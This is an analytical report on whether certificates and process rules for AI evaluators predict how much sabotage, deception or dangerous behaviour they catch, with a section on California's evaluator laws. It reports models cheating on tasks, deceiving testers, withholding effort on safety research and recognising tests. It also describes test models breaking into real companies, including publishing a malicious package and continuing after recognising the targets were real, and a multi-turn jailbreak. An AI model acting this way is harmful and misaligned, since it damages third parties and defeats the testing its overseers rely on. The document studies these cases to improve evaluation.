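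The 25 auditors did 104 audits in total. They received one project at a time and knew that each had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. For each project, they had 90 minutes of working time, the full code, logs of the work, help from AI models, and unlimited computing power to rerun experiments.

The auditors thought sabotage was more likely than not in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects (55%) and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones (35%). If each of those judgments counts as a warning, the likelihood ratio of a warning is about 1.6, barely better than that of the invented certificate in the first section. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged, fewer than one warning in 50 would be right. By a standard measure of accuracy, the auditors' probability estimates were slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

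The auditors also tried to identify the 33 flaws the saboteur had put into the projects. Across all the chances auditors had to find a flaw, they fully identified it 17% of the time and partly identified it another 9%. Sixteen of the flaws were not even partly identified by any auditor.

Auditors who find one serious flaw can still miss others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but all five missed two other serious flaws. A report of an impressive discovery may therefore make readers too confident that the evaluator missed nothing else.

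Shenoy and colleagues also gave the projects to nine AI models, which could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol 27% and GPT-6 Astra 26%. With so few projects, their lead over the human auditors could be due to chance, but more capable models tended to find more flaws. Detection rates may therefore rise as AI improves, although the models being audited will presumably also get better at sabotage. There were 13 flaws that no human or AI auditor fully identified.

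Real audits could catch more or less sabotage than these rates suggest. They might catch more because the auditors here had only ninety minutes, while the saboteur had unlimited time to think and knew the honest result in advance, which a real saboteur might not. But this saboteur had to attack every project. A real one could act only when it expected to succeed, and nobody identified a flaw in the attacks that this saboteur rated hardest to catch. All the sabotage also came from one person, so the rates may depend on that person's skill and habits.

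### Catches and misses in real models

In published cases from 2026, evaluators and developers found real problems, but most of these cases are hard to score. An outside evaluator gets credit for a catch only if the developer missed the problem or disputed it. METR's discovery of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was good work, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had missed the cheating.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a clearer case of an outsider challenging a developer. But their disagreement about the early-warning threshold was over how to interpret the evidence about the models' abilities, and METR did not find a dangerous behaviour that Anthropic had missed.

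OpenAI's own staff made the most consequential reported catch. In September 2026, the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal story, reports that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing before a planned October release.

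The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, even when the company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. It doesn't show how often those tests catch a problem, because if OpenAI's staff had missed similar behaviour in an earlier model, there would have been no announcement. It is also unclear whether an outside evaluator, with less time and access, would have reached the same conclusion.

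In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported another OpenAI case, in which an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing of its hacking abilities. The test was meant to measure hacking, so OpenAI seems to have discovered partly by accident that the model could get out. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The next section covers similar incidents in Anthropic's tests.

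OpenAI also found that models had withheld help from its safety researchers without saying so. According to Shenoy and colleagues, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks presented as safety research than similar tasks that were not. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded cases where the model openly refused or said it intended to withhold help.

| Case in 2026 | Who found it | What they were examining | Why it is hard to score |
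|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Length of tasks the model could complete | OpenAI may already have known |
| Threshold in Anthropic's risk report | METR | Anthropic's argument about risk | A dispute about judgment, without a known answer |
| Deception by GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Safety before release | No count of what the same tests missed |
| Unreleased model reaching outside systems | OpenAI | Hacking ability | Partly an accident of the test |
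| Poor work by GPT-6 Astra on safety research | OpenAI | The model's help with research | Unclear whether anyone had tested for it earlier |

OpenAI's staff made three of these five discoveries. That doesn't show they are better evaluators than METR, because developers can test a model for longer and with deeper access, and they decide which of their own findings to publish.

Misses are even harder to establish. When a model causes harm after release, its evaluator is at fault only if the behaviour was within the scope of the evaluation and present in the version tested. An evaluator hired to test whether a model helps users build biological weapons has not failed if the model later deceives its users, though whoever chose the scope may have. To establish a miss, whoever is counting misses also needs access to the evaluation, even if it isn't public.

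GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difficulty. Earlier in the year, Kirk and colleagues had tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research unprompted, and found no sabotage in the deployments they examined, according to Shenoy and colleagues. OpenAI's later finding of withheld effort in GPT-6 Astra doesn't prove that this test failed, because the study came out before the model and the researchers may not have been looking for withheld effort. Their result could have been correct for the models and tasks they examined and still have given OpenAI little information about its next model.

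### Would another evaluator get the same result?

When the right answer is unknown, people often check whether different evaluators agree. The closest thing to a test of such agreement in AI is a series of joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which tested AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. Participants came from eight countries and the European Commission.

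In the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes helped prepare them and judge the results in their own languages. In the half on hacking, three participants first made sure their setups matched, then each changed different settings. This was a sensible way to improve the tests, but the institutes did not each evaluate the same model independently and then compare verdicts, so the exercise can't show how often they would disagree if they did.

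An evaluation's result can depend heavily on who judges the model's behaviour. Evaluators often use a second AI model as a judge because people are slow and expensive. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that two AI judges disagreed with human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases on average about whether an agent had behaved safely. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient than the humans. Agents sometimes started a harmful task, then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but an AI judge sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task. The human judges also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

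Evaluators can also miss an ability by chance. In the hacking tests, two models tried each of 79 fairly simple challenges ten times. On 49% of the challenges, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and the other model did so on 57%. An evaluator who ran each challenge only once could easily have concluded that a model lacked an ability it had. If a model can solve a challenge 30% of the time, one attempt will miss this ability 70% of the time, five attempts 17% of the time, and ten attempts 3% of the time.

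Many of the other choices made little difference. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on its success, and raising the amount of text it could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra solutions. The choice of challenges mattered far more. Agents also ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so bugs rather than a lack of skill may have caused some failures.

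Automated audits can be much more sensitive to their setup. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri. In Petri, one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another, and AI judges score the result from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the models the same and changed only the background material they gave the auditing model.

For reward hacking on programming tasks, the results varied greatly with the material given to the auditing model. When it could read records of the target model's behaviour on a related test, the average score rose in all four pairs of auditing and target models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. When it instead received real software as inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs already scored too low to fall much further.

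An honest evaluator could therefore report that a model almost never cheats, while another reports that it cheats a lot. The records of past behaviour raised the scores, but a short summary of the related test produced most of the same increase, probably because it gave the auditing model better ideas. The effect disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently, and neither kind of material consistently changed the results for two other behaviours. Anyone comparing two evaluators' scores would need to know these details, which a certificate is unlikely to include.

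### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. This may be false if the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Taylor and colleagues cite several studies in which leading models could tell something about the circumstances of a test or behaved differently during it.

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when models can recognise tests, because a dangerous model that recognises the test may pass it. Suppose an evaluator catches a dangerous behaviour 80% of the time when the model doesn't recognise the test, but only 10% of the time when it does. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time, the overall detection rate is 45%. In the first section's example, a clean report would then lower the chance of danger from 10% to about 6%, compared with about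 2% if dangerous models never recognised the test.

Repeating the test may not fix this. If recognition were down to chance on each test, a dangerous model would pass five in a row only about 5% of the time. But if half of dangerous models always recognise the test and the other half never do, about 30% of all dangerous models will pass all five. Five clean results would then look like strong evidence, even though they would mostly reflect the same mistake repeated. Similarly, about 80 evaluations missed the same flaw in Infineon's chips.

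The effect on bad results is less clear, because recognising a test can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. In the joint exercise, an agent asked to create a fake identity and use it in an official application did so while describing the task as a simulation. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. Even so, a test in which a model does something dangerous usually deserves more attention than one in which it does nothing.

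Counting the models that visibly recognise a test gives only a lower limit on how many do, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In the English tests on fraud and leaks, Seah and colleagues noticed at least two cases of visible recognition for one agent and five for the other, out of 156 tasks each. In most of Slater and colleagues' audits, the judges saw little or no sign of awareness. Both results are reassuring only about obvious cases. The institutes recommend more realistic tasks and tools, which should help, but nobody can be sure that a test is realistic enough for a model more capable than the ones it was tried on.

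### Do an evaluator's certificates predict its detection rate?

None of the experiments above compared certified evaluators with uncertified ones, so they can't show whether certificates predict detection. The nearest evidence is on auditors' experience, from Shenoy and colleagues' study. Among the fifteen auditors who answered a questionnaire about their background, neither experience in machine learning nor in AI safety was clearly related to the share of serious flaws they found. Auditors in the study also didn't clearly improve with practice, although they learned the right answer after each audit.

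This is weak evidence, because some of the experience categories contained only one or two people, and some auditors got harder projects by chance. Shenoy and colleagues still think that auditors with more experience of safety research might do much better. But if credentials strongly predicted who finds sabotage, these results would probably show at least a hint of it.

The comparison suggested in the first section has certified and uncertified evaluators search the same models. It would properly measure the link between certification and detection if researchers added some harmless models to count false alarms. Every evaluator would need the same access, time and budget, since AuditBench and the sandbagging experiment both show that these can change the result. Researchers would also need to record which certificate each evaluator held on the day of the test and what it covered.

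Such a study would need many evaluators. Suppose that evaluators' true detection rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points, and that each evaluator searches for ten planted behaviours. If certified evaluators catch 10 percentage points more on average, the study would need about 75 certified and 75 uncertified evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap were 20 points, it would need about 19 of each. Planting more behaviours would reduce these numbers only to a limit. Even with perfect measurements of every evaluator's detection rate, the study would need about 35 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

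The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work, so a convincing study of certified organisations may not be possible for years. Researchers could test individual teams instead, but most of the certificates described earlier belong to organisations. For now, measuring one evaluator's detection rate directly would be much easier than proving that a certificate predicts it.

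## Which process requirements affect what an AI evaluator finds?

A certificate includes many requirements, and some probably affect what an evaluator finds much more than others. An evaluator that can read a model's reasoning, spends weeks testing it and employs expert hackers should find more than one that does none of these things. Process certification would therefore be most useful if certifiers checked the requirements that change what evaluators find. The evidence for access and effort is fairly direct, while the evidence for expertise and independence comes mostly from other fields.

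### Access to the model and the developer

Some evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they can only send a model messages and read its answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work by Casper and colleagues to argue that this is not enough for many rigorous audits. AuditBench partly supports this argument. Controlling the input format helped the searcher a great deal, but tools for reading the model's internal activity often did not.

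Access to a model's written reasoning can change how much an evaluator should trust a reassuring result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge, then checked whether it would fail on purpose. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to doubt the result.

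Internal documents matter most when an evaluator is checking a developer's argument. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It is unclear whether METR could have reached this view from public documents alone, and finding a weak argument is different from finding a dangerous behaviour. Still, an evaluator that cannot see the evidence behind a claim can do little to check it.

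Recommendations differ on how much access evaluators should get. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside a developer get the same access as its senior staff doing similar work. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for finding risks that outside tests would miss.

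The Forum's rule protects secrets better, but it requires someone to decide in advance what the evaluator will need. An evaluator who notices something odd may need a file that nobody thought to include. If the developer then decides whether to provide it, the developer can limit what the evaluator investigates.

### Effort and repetition

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability by trying different instructions, giving the model better tools and letting it work for longer. An evaluator who does this badly may report that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it only needed more help.

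The token budget an evaluator gives a model can greatly affect the results. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test in which models tried to break into simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. In the international joint exercise, going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost nothing. That exercise used fairly simple challenges, which probably explains the difference, since a larger budget helps most on long tasks. A certifier therefore couldn't sensibly require the same budget for every test.

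Effort matters just as much for testing safeguards. UK AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack method that got past its safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI says the experts used its coding tool, Codex, to build software that continued the attack across many turns and after the model blocked a request. Evaluators who only typed requests by hand might have concluded that the safeguards were strong.

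If evaluators tune their instructions until a model does well on certain questions, its score on those questions will overstate its ability. The July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, therefore recommends splitting the questions. Evaluators would typically use 70% to 80% for tuning and keep the rest for the final result.

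Using only some of the questions for the final test makes its result less precise. With 100 questions, an evaluator might have 25 left for the final test. If the model answers about half of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%, compared with roughly 40% to 60% for all 100. The network recognises that the number of questions matters more than the percentages, so an evaluator with a very large set can keep more of it for the final test.

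Repeating a test is the simplest way to catch rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, ten runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it, 100 runs about 63% and 300 runs about 95%. The network recommends several trials per question but lets the evaluator choose how many. This is reasonable for measuring an average score, but someone relying on a report that found no dangerous behaviour needs to know how many runs it is based on.

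Reporting uncertainty honestly doesn't help an evaluator find anything, but it does stop readers from mistaking a short search for a thorough one. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if they have pushed the model as far as they can and its performance is still improving. A certifier could check quite easily whether an evaluator does this.

### Skill and independence

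The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that results from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards) depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity. It also gives a good reason to use specialists. A chemist knows alternative notations for a dangerous compound and can check whether a safeguard detects them, which a general AI researcher may not think to do.

It is much less clear that a certifier can recognise such skill from a CV. In the factory audits, better-trained teams reported more violations, but Shenoy and colleagues found no clear link between auditors' experience and the share of serious flaws those auditors found in sabotaged research. Requiring a biologist for biological tests seems sensible because it makes some discoveries possible. The case for requiring five years' experience in AI safety is weaker.

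Using several evaluators might help more. If three evaluators each have an independent 50% chance of finding a problem, at least one will find it about 88% of the time. The gain is smaller if they think alike, as the chip laboratories probably did. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed that September, asks developers to bring in several organisations with different expertise. It also asks them to encourage evaluators to share where their conclusions differ. This is useful because an agreed summary can leave out a problem that only one evaluator noticed.

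The letter's conditions for independence include full editorial control for the evaluator and a ban on payment that depends on the findings. They also bar the developer from owning or governing the evaluator or having other significant business with it. Gujarat's pollution audits are the best evidence that such conditions can matter, although the experiment changed several things at once. Editorial control mainly affects what readers learn, but it may also affect what the evaluator investigates, since an evaluator has little reason to spend a week on a question if the developer can block publication of the answer.

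Rules about money and ownership leave other kinds of pressure in place. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's AEF-1 standard for this reason. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the developer during the evaluation and fears that a harsh report would lose him both the job and any future access. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers and that the standard can't stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators. The concern about access is hard to address while developers choose their own evaluators. But the example is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured how much such pressures change what AI evaluators report.

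*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't get too close to the developer. This fits the finding that factory auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before. But each new team has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Gujarat also limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and its auditors still filed false reports.

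### Records that others can check

Good records mostly help other people find what the evaluator missed. The international network recommends keeping complete logs of what the model received and did, along with the model version, exact code and all settings. It also recommends reading transcripts, especially those of failed or unusual runs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should report about their tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how they ran the tests and how the results informed decisions.

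Reviewing a model's apparent successes can substantially change an evaluator's estimate. OpenAI reports that METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, gave a time horizon of about 13 hours when every apparent success counted. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and found that some came from cheating. Nobody could have made this correction if METR had kept only the scores.

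According to UK AISI's summary, an essay by Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency, except for details such as biological or hacking data and jailbreaking methods. These details could help criminals. They could also end up in a later model's training data, which would make the test less useful. Instead of requiring full publication, a certifier could ask whether an outside reviewer can see the full logs in confidence.

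### Tests that reached real companies

An evaluator can also cause harm. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that this was a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

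In one test, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real website in four runs, took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

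An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach before the announcement had noticed anything.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built the environments. Anthropic says it regularly runs such tests before release, and it blames the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies. The tests ran on machines separate from Anthropic's sensitive systems, and the models had kept their safety training. But Anthropic had turned off the filters that would normally block hacking, so that it could measure the models' full ability. Irregular usually checks that its fictional targets don't match real companies, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape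 incidents*, but it missed this match.

The most important controls were absent. Nobody had properly verified that the environment was closed, the instructions set no limits on where the model could look, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop them. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had depended mainly on one safeguard, setting up the environment correctly. It is unclear whether Irregular held an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, so the incidents aren't evidence for or against either.

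The three incidents support several of the requirements that affect detection. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Before then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. Checking a random tenth of these runs would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six.

Anthropic's July search was also incomplete. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Preparing the files for METR led Anthropic to find the gap before METR had begun its investigation, which is a good argument for keeping full records and showing them to outsiders.

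In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered several supporting claims weak. METR's confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. At that point, nobody had noticed the January break-in, which is a reason to be careful about relying on a lack of known incidents. The break-in doesn't refute METR's conclusion, because it happened in testing and involved an early version.

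Anthropic also changed its explanation after more work on the transcripts. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It then reran the models from points in the middle of the transcripts and changed the evidence they were given. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers strengthened the evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

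Repeated runs also cast doubt on the most encouraging result. The research model had stopped the attack by itself, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested in July that newer models might behave better. When Anthropic reran that model, it continued the attack most of the time, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Two newer models still did better than Mythos 5 in tests modelled on the Mythos 5 case, doing seriously harmful things about 30% of the time compared with roughly 80%, although Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict real behaviour.

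The incidents also show that access to a model's reasoning is not always enough to find a problem. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the old transcripts. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

### Why requirements that protect others still matter

Some requirements protect third parties or the developer without making an evaluator better at finding problems. Information security is the clearest example, and keeping dangerous tests away from the internet is another.

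These requirements can still decide whether an evaluation happens. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, so the tests could produce no findings during the pause. It has resumed them, but now asks everyone who tests such models with weakened safeguards to isolate the test and verify the isolation before every run, state what the model may attack, and use a monitor that can end a run. It also asks them to have the model try to escape the environment before the evaluation begins.

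Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may start looking elsewhere. This should also improve detection, since an impossible challenge makes a capable model look weak. Monitoring can help too. The transcripts of these tests contained some of the most serious misbehaviour Anthropic had seen in its models, and its other checks before release had given no warning of anything so severe.

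Other protections, such as blocking internet access, can make a test less informative. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes necessary because real attackers use the internet. UK AISI deliberately allowed it in a July 2026 test, and models again went beyond what the testers had authorised. UK AISI had told the models which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. OpenAI (2026) describes two of the 19 events, both involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a login token that another developer's model had left in public view.

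Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity about an hour later. The earliest break-in at Irregular went undetected for about seven months. The two tests differed in many ways, but the comparison is some evidence that monitoring limits damage even when it doesn't prevent an incident.

UK AISI was also more open than Irregular afterwards. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the institute named the models, counted the incidents and committed to an independent review. Irregular did not give a total, although Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed break-ins during its tests. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that outsiders could not test anything in Irregular's account. Given this, a buyer could reasonably doubt that Irregular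 would report other awkward findings openly.

### What the four main guides require

Four guides set out how to conduct outside evaluations. Two come from organisations with an interest in how these evaluations are conducted, because OpenAI develops the models and the Frontier Model Forum represents developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1 in December 2025, is a network of evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

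| Guide | Main subject | Conduct it covers | Closest thing to proof of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network, July 2026 | Automated tests of ability, using existing questions | Elicitation, repeated trials, uncertainty, logs, reading transcripts | Comparing automated graders and scanners with human judgments |
| AEF-1, December 2025 | Operating conditions for independent evaluations | Conflicts of interest, including employment and ownership | None among the rules that Bak-Coleman discusses |
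| OpenAI, May 2026 | Test setups and the validity of results | Tools and budget, checks for cheating, refusals and deliberate failure | Evidence that a particular result is valid |
| Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | How developers use outside assessors | Rigour, expertise, access, security | Repeating a developer's tests to confirm the results |

Nearly everything in the table concerns conduct, and an evaluator can meet every requirement there without showing what share of known problems it can find. The closest is the international network's recommendation that evaluators who use an AI model to grade answers, or to search transcripts for cheating, compare its decisions with human ones on a representative sample. This comparison measures how well one tool detects something, and a certifier could ask for the results. But a grader can only judge what the tested model did during the test,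 so it could agree with people every time even if the questions failed to bring out the dangerous behaviour.

The network's guide also leaves out many of the evaluations that matter most for safety. It does not cover attacks on safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. OpenAI also does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment. An evaluator could follow both guides closely and still have little guidance on how to detect whether a model deceives its users.

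OpenAI's guide is the most useful for judging a single report. It asks evaluators to state exactly what they are claiming, what they tested and how they looked for distorted results. These details could help a reader spot an evaluator who drew a strong conclusion from a weak test. They would help less if an evaluator looked for cheating and described the search accurately but failed to recognise the cheating that was there.

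Anthropic's new rules for hacking tests go further on containment than any of these guides appear to go on detection. They have the model try to break out of the environment first, so the evaluator learns whether the containment works instead of only recording that someone configured it.

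## What do new laws and government policies require of AI evaluators?

New laws and government policies on AI evaluators mostly deal with their qualifications, independence and records. None of the measures described here requires an evaluator to show how much dangerous behaviour it has caught or missed, but some would let a regulator ask for this evidence. The most important of these is a California law, because state officials are still working out its detailed criteria.

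### Why California began with the evaluators

California lawmakers tried several times to make AI companies hire outside auditors. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, would have required large developers to have an auditor check every year whether they followed their own safety protocols. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. Similar requirements were also removed from bills on health care AI and companion chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). By July 2026, the state had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems.

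The committee suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of any agreement on who may conduct an audit and what standards they must apply. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations had used this argument in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, which called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted auditors to have certificates confirming their expertise and to face legal consequences for misconduct.

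On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. Neither law requires a developer to hire an evaluator.

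### What an IVO must show

The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider, "at a minimum", whether an applicant can assess risks and choose suitable methods, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. The applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to check the application.

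An evaluator could satisfy all of this with good CVs, a sensible test plan and a conflict-of-interest policy. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, mentions requirements to ensure that IVOs use "credible methodologies". But a method can look credible on paper and still miss a lot, as the payment-card scanners did in the fake-shop experiment.

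However, the agency can ask for more, because the law's criteria are only a minimum. The word "demonstrated" is a good reason to do so, since finding hidden problems in a test is an obvious way to demonstrate expertise. It is unclear whether the agency will interpret the law this way. The law also requires it to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. This could save evaluators some paperwork, but existing standards mostly leave out detection, so the agency might leave it out too.

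An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This prevents the crudest conflict of interest, but a market rate can be too low to pay for real work, as it was in Gujarat. And an evaluator still has a reason to be lenient if it expects to lose the next contract over a harsh report. The agency must also consider whether financial relationships affect an evaluator's judgment, so it could write stricter rules.

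The law's independence criterion is whether an evaluator is free from the assessed company's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations". It is unclear whether this would rule out letting the company block publication, as OpenAI had the right to do for parts of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Losing a designation

The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. These must take into account failures to follow standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, and cybersecurity lapses. The law does not specifically mention failing to notice a dangerous model, but this might fall under another ground, conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the evaluator's competence.

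Suspending an evaluator for a single miss would usually be a mistake. An evaluator that catches 80% of problems has about an 89% chance of missing at least one out of ten, so such a strict rule would soon remove nearly every evaluator. A pattern of misses would be much better evidence, but the agency has no routine way to detect one. Each IVO must report every year on its standards and methods, and on changes to its funding, governance and application. It does not have to report how many models it evaluated, what it found, or which problems were discovered later. If the agency required this information from the start, it would gradually build a record, though an incomplete one, of how well IVOs detect problems.

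A court might examine this record before the agency does. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the standards the agency has identified is relevant to the case but not conclusive. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for a voluntary audit and to want a clean result. But a plaintiff's lawyer would have just as good a reason to ask how often the evaluator misses problems, and few evaluators could answer.

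### How SB 813 changed before it passed

The draft of 16 June 2026 differed considerably from the law. It would have created a commission to write two tiers of standards for AI systems. The lower tier covered compliance with state law, and the upper tier was for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum, followed emerging best practices, and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" that promote safety. An IVO would have been an auditor with proven expertise in judging whether systems met the upper tier.

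| | Draft of 16 June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | A new seven-member commission | The existing Government Operations Agency |
| What an IVO must be able to judge | Whether an AI system exceeds minimum requirements and achieves "demonstrable outcomes" | The risks an AI system poses, and which metrics and methods to use |
| Staff expertise and conflicts of interest | Not criteria for becoming an IVO | Criteria for becoming an IVO |
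| Cybersecurity lapses | Not a listed ground for suspension | A listed ground for suspension |
| Checking whether standards work | Commission may run voluntary pilots | No equivalent |

The "demonstrable outcomes" were those of the AI systems, not the evaluators, so an evaluator could have become an IVO without showing what share of unsafe systems it recognised. The phrase might still have helped a little, because an evaluator can't judge a system's outcomes by reading only the developer's policies.

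The draft also required an IVO to be able to verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. This seems unrealistic, because nobody could honestly guarantee how a model will behave under conditions that haven't arisen yet. The signed law requires only that an IVO be able to assess risks, which is easier to test.

The more regrettable loss is the clause that let pilots test whether the standards worked. A pilot could have checked whether evaluators that met the standard found more planted problems than those that didn't. The agency may still be able to run such a study, but the law no longer mentions it.

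Some of the changes match objections from business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport. TechNet, a trade association, objected to a state-specific definition of what "substantially exceeds compliance". The signed law has neither the commission nor the two tiers. Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know a lot about what a good evaluation requires, but their employers have an interest in criteria that an undemanding evaluator could meet.

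### The auditor registry

AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

This definition probably leaves out much of the work that matters for safety. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires seems to be doing a covered audit. METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete probably don't count, because they test the model's abilities rather than the developer's legal compliance. An evaluator could therefore do important safety work without having to register.

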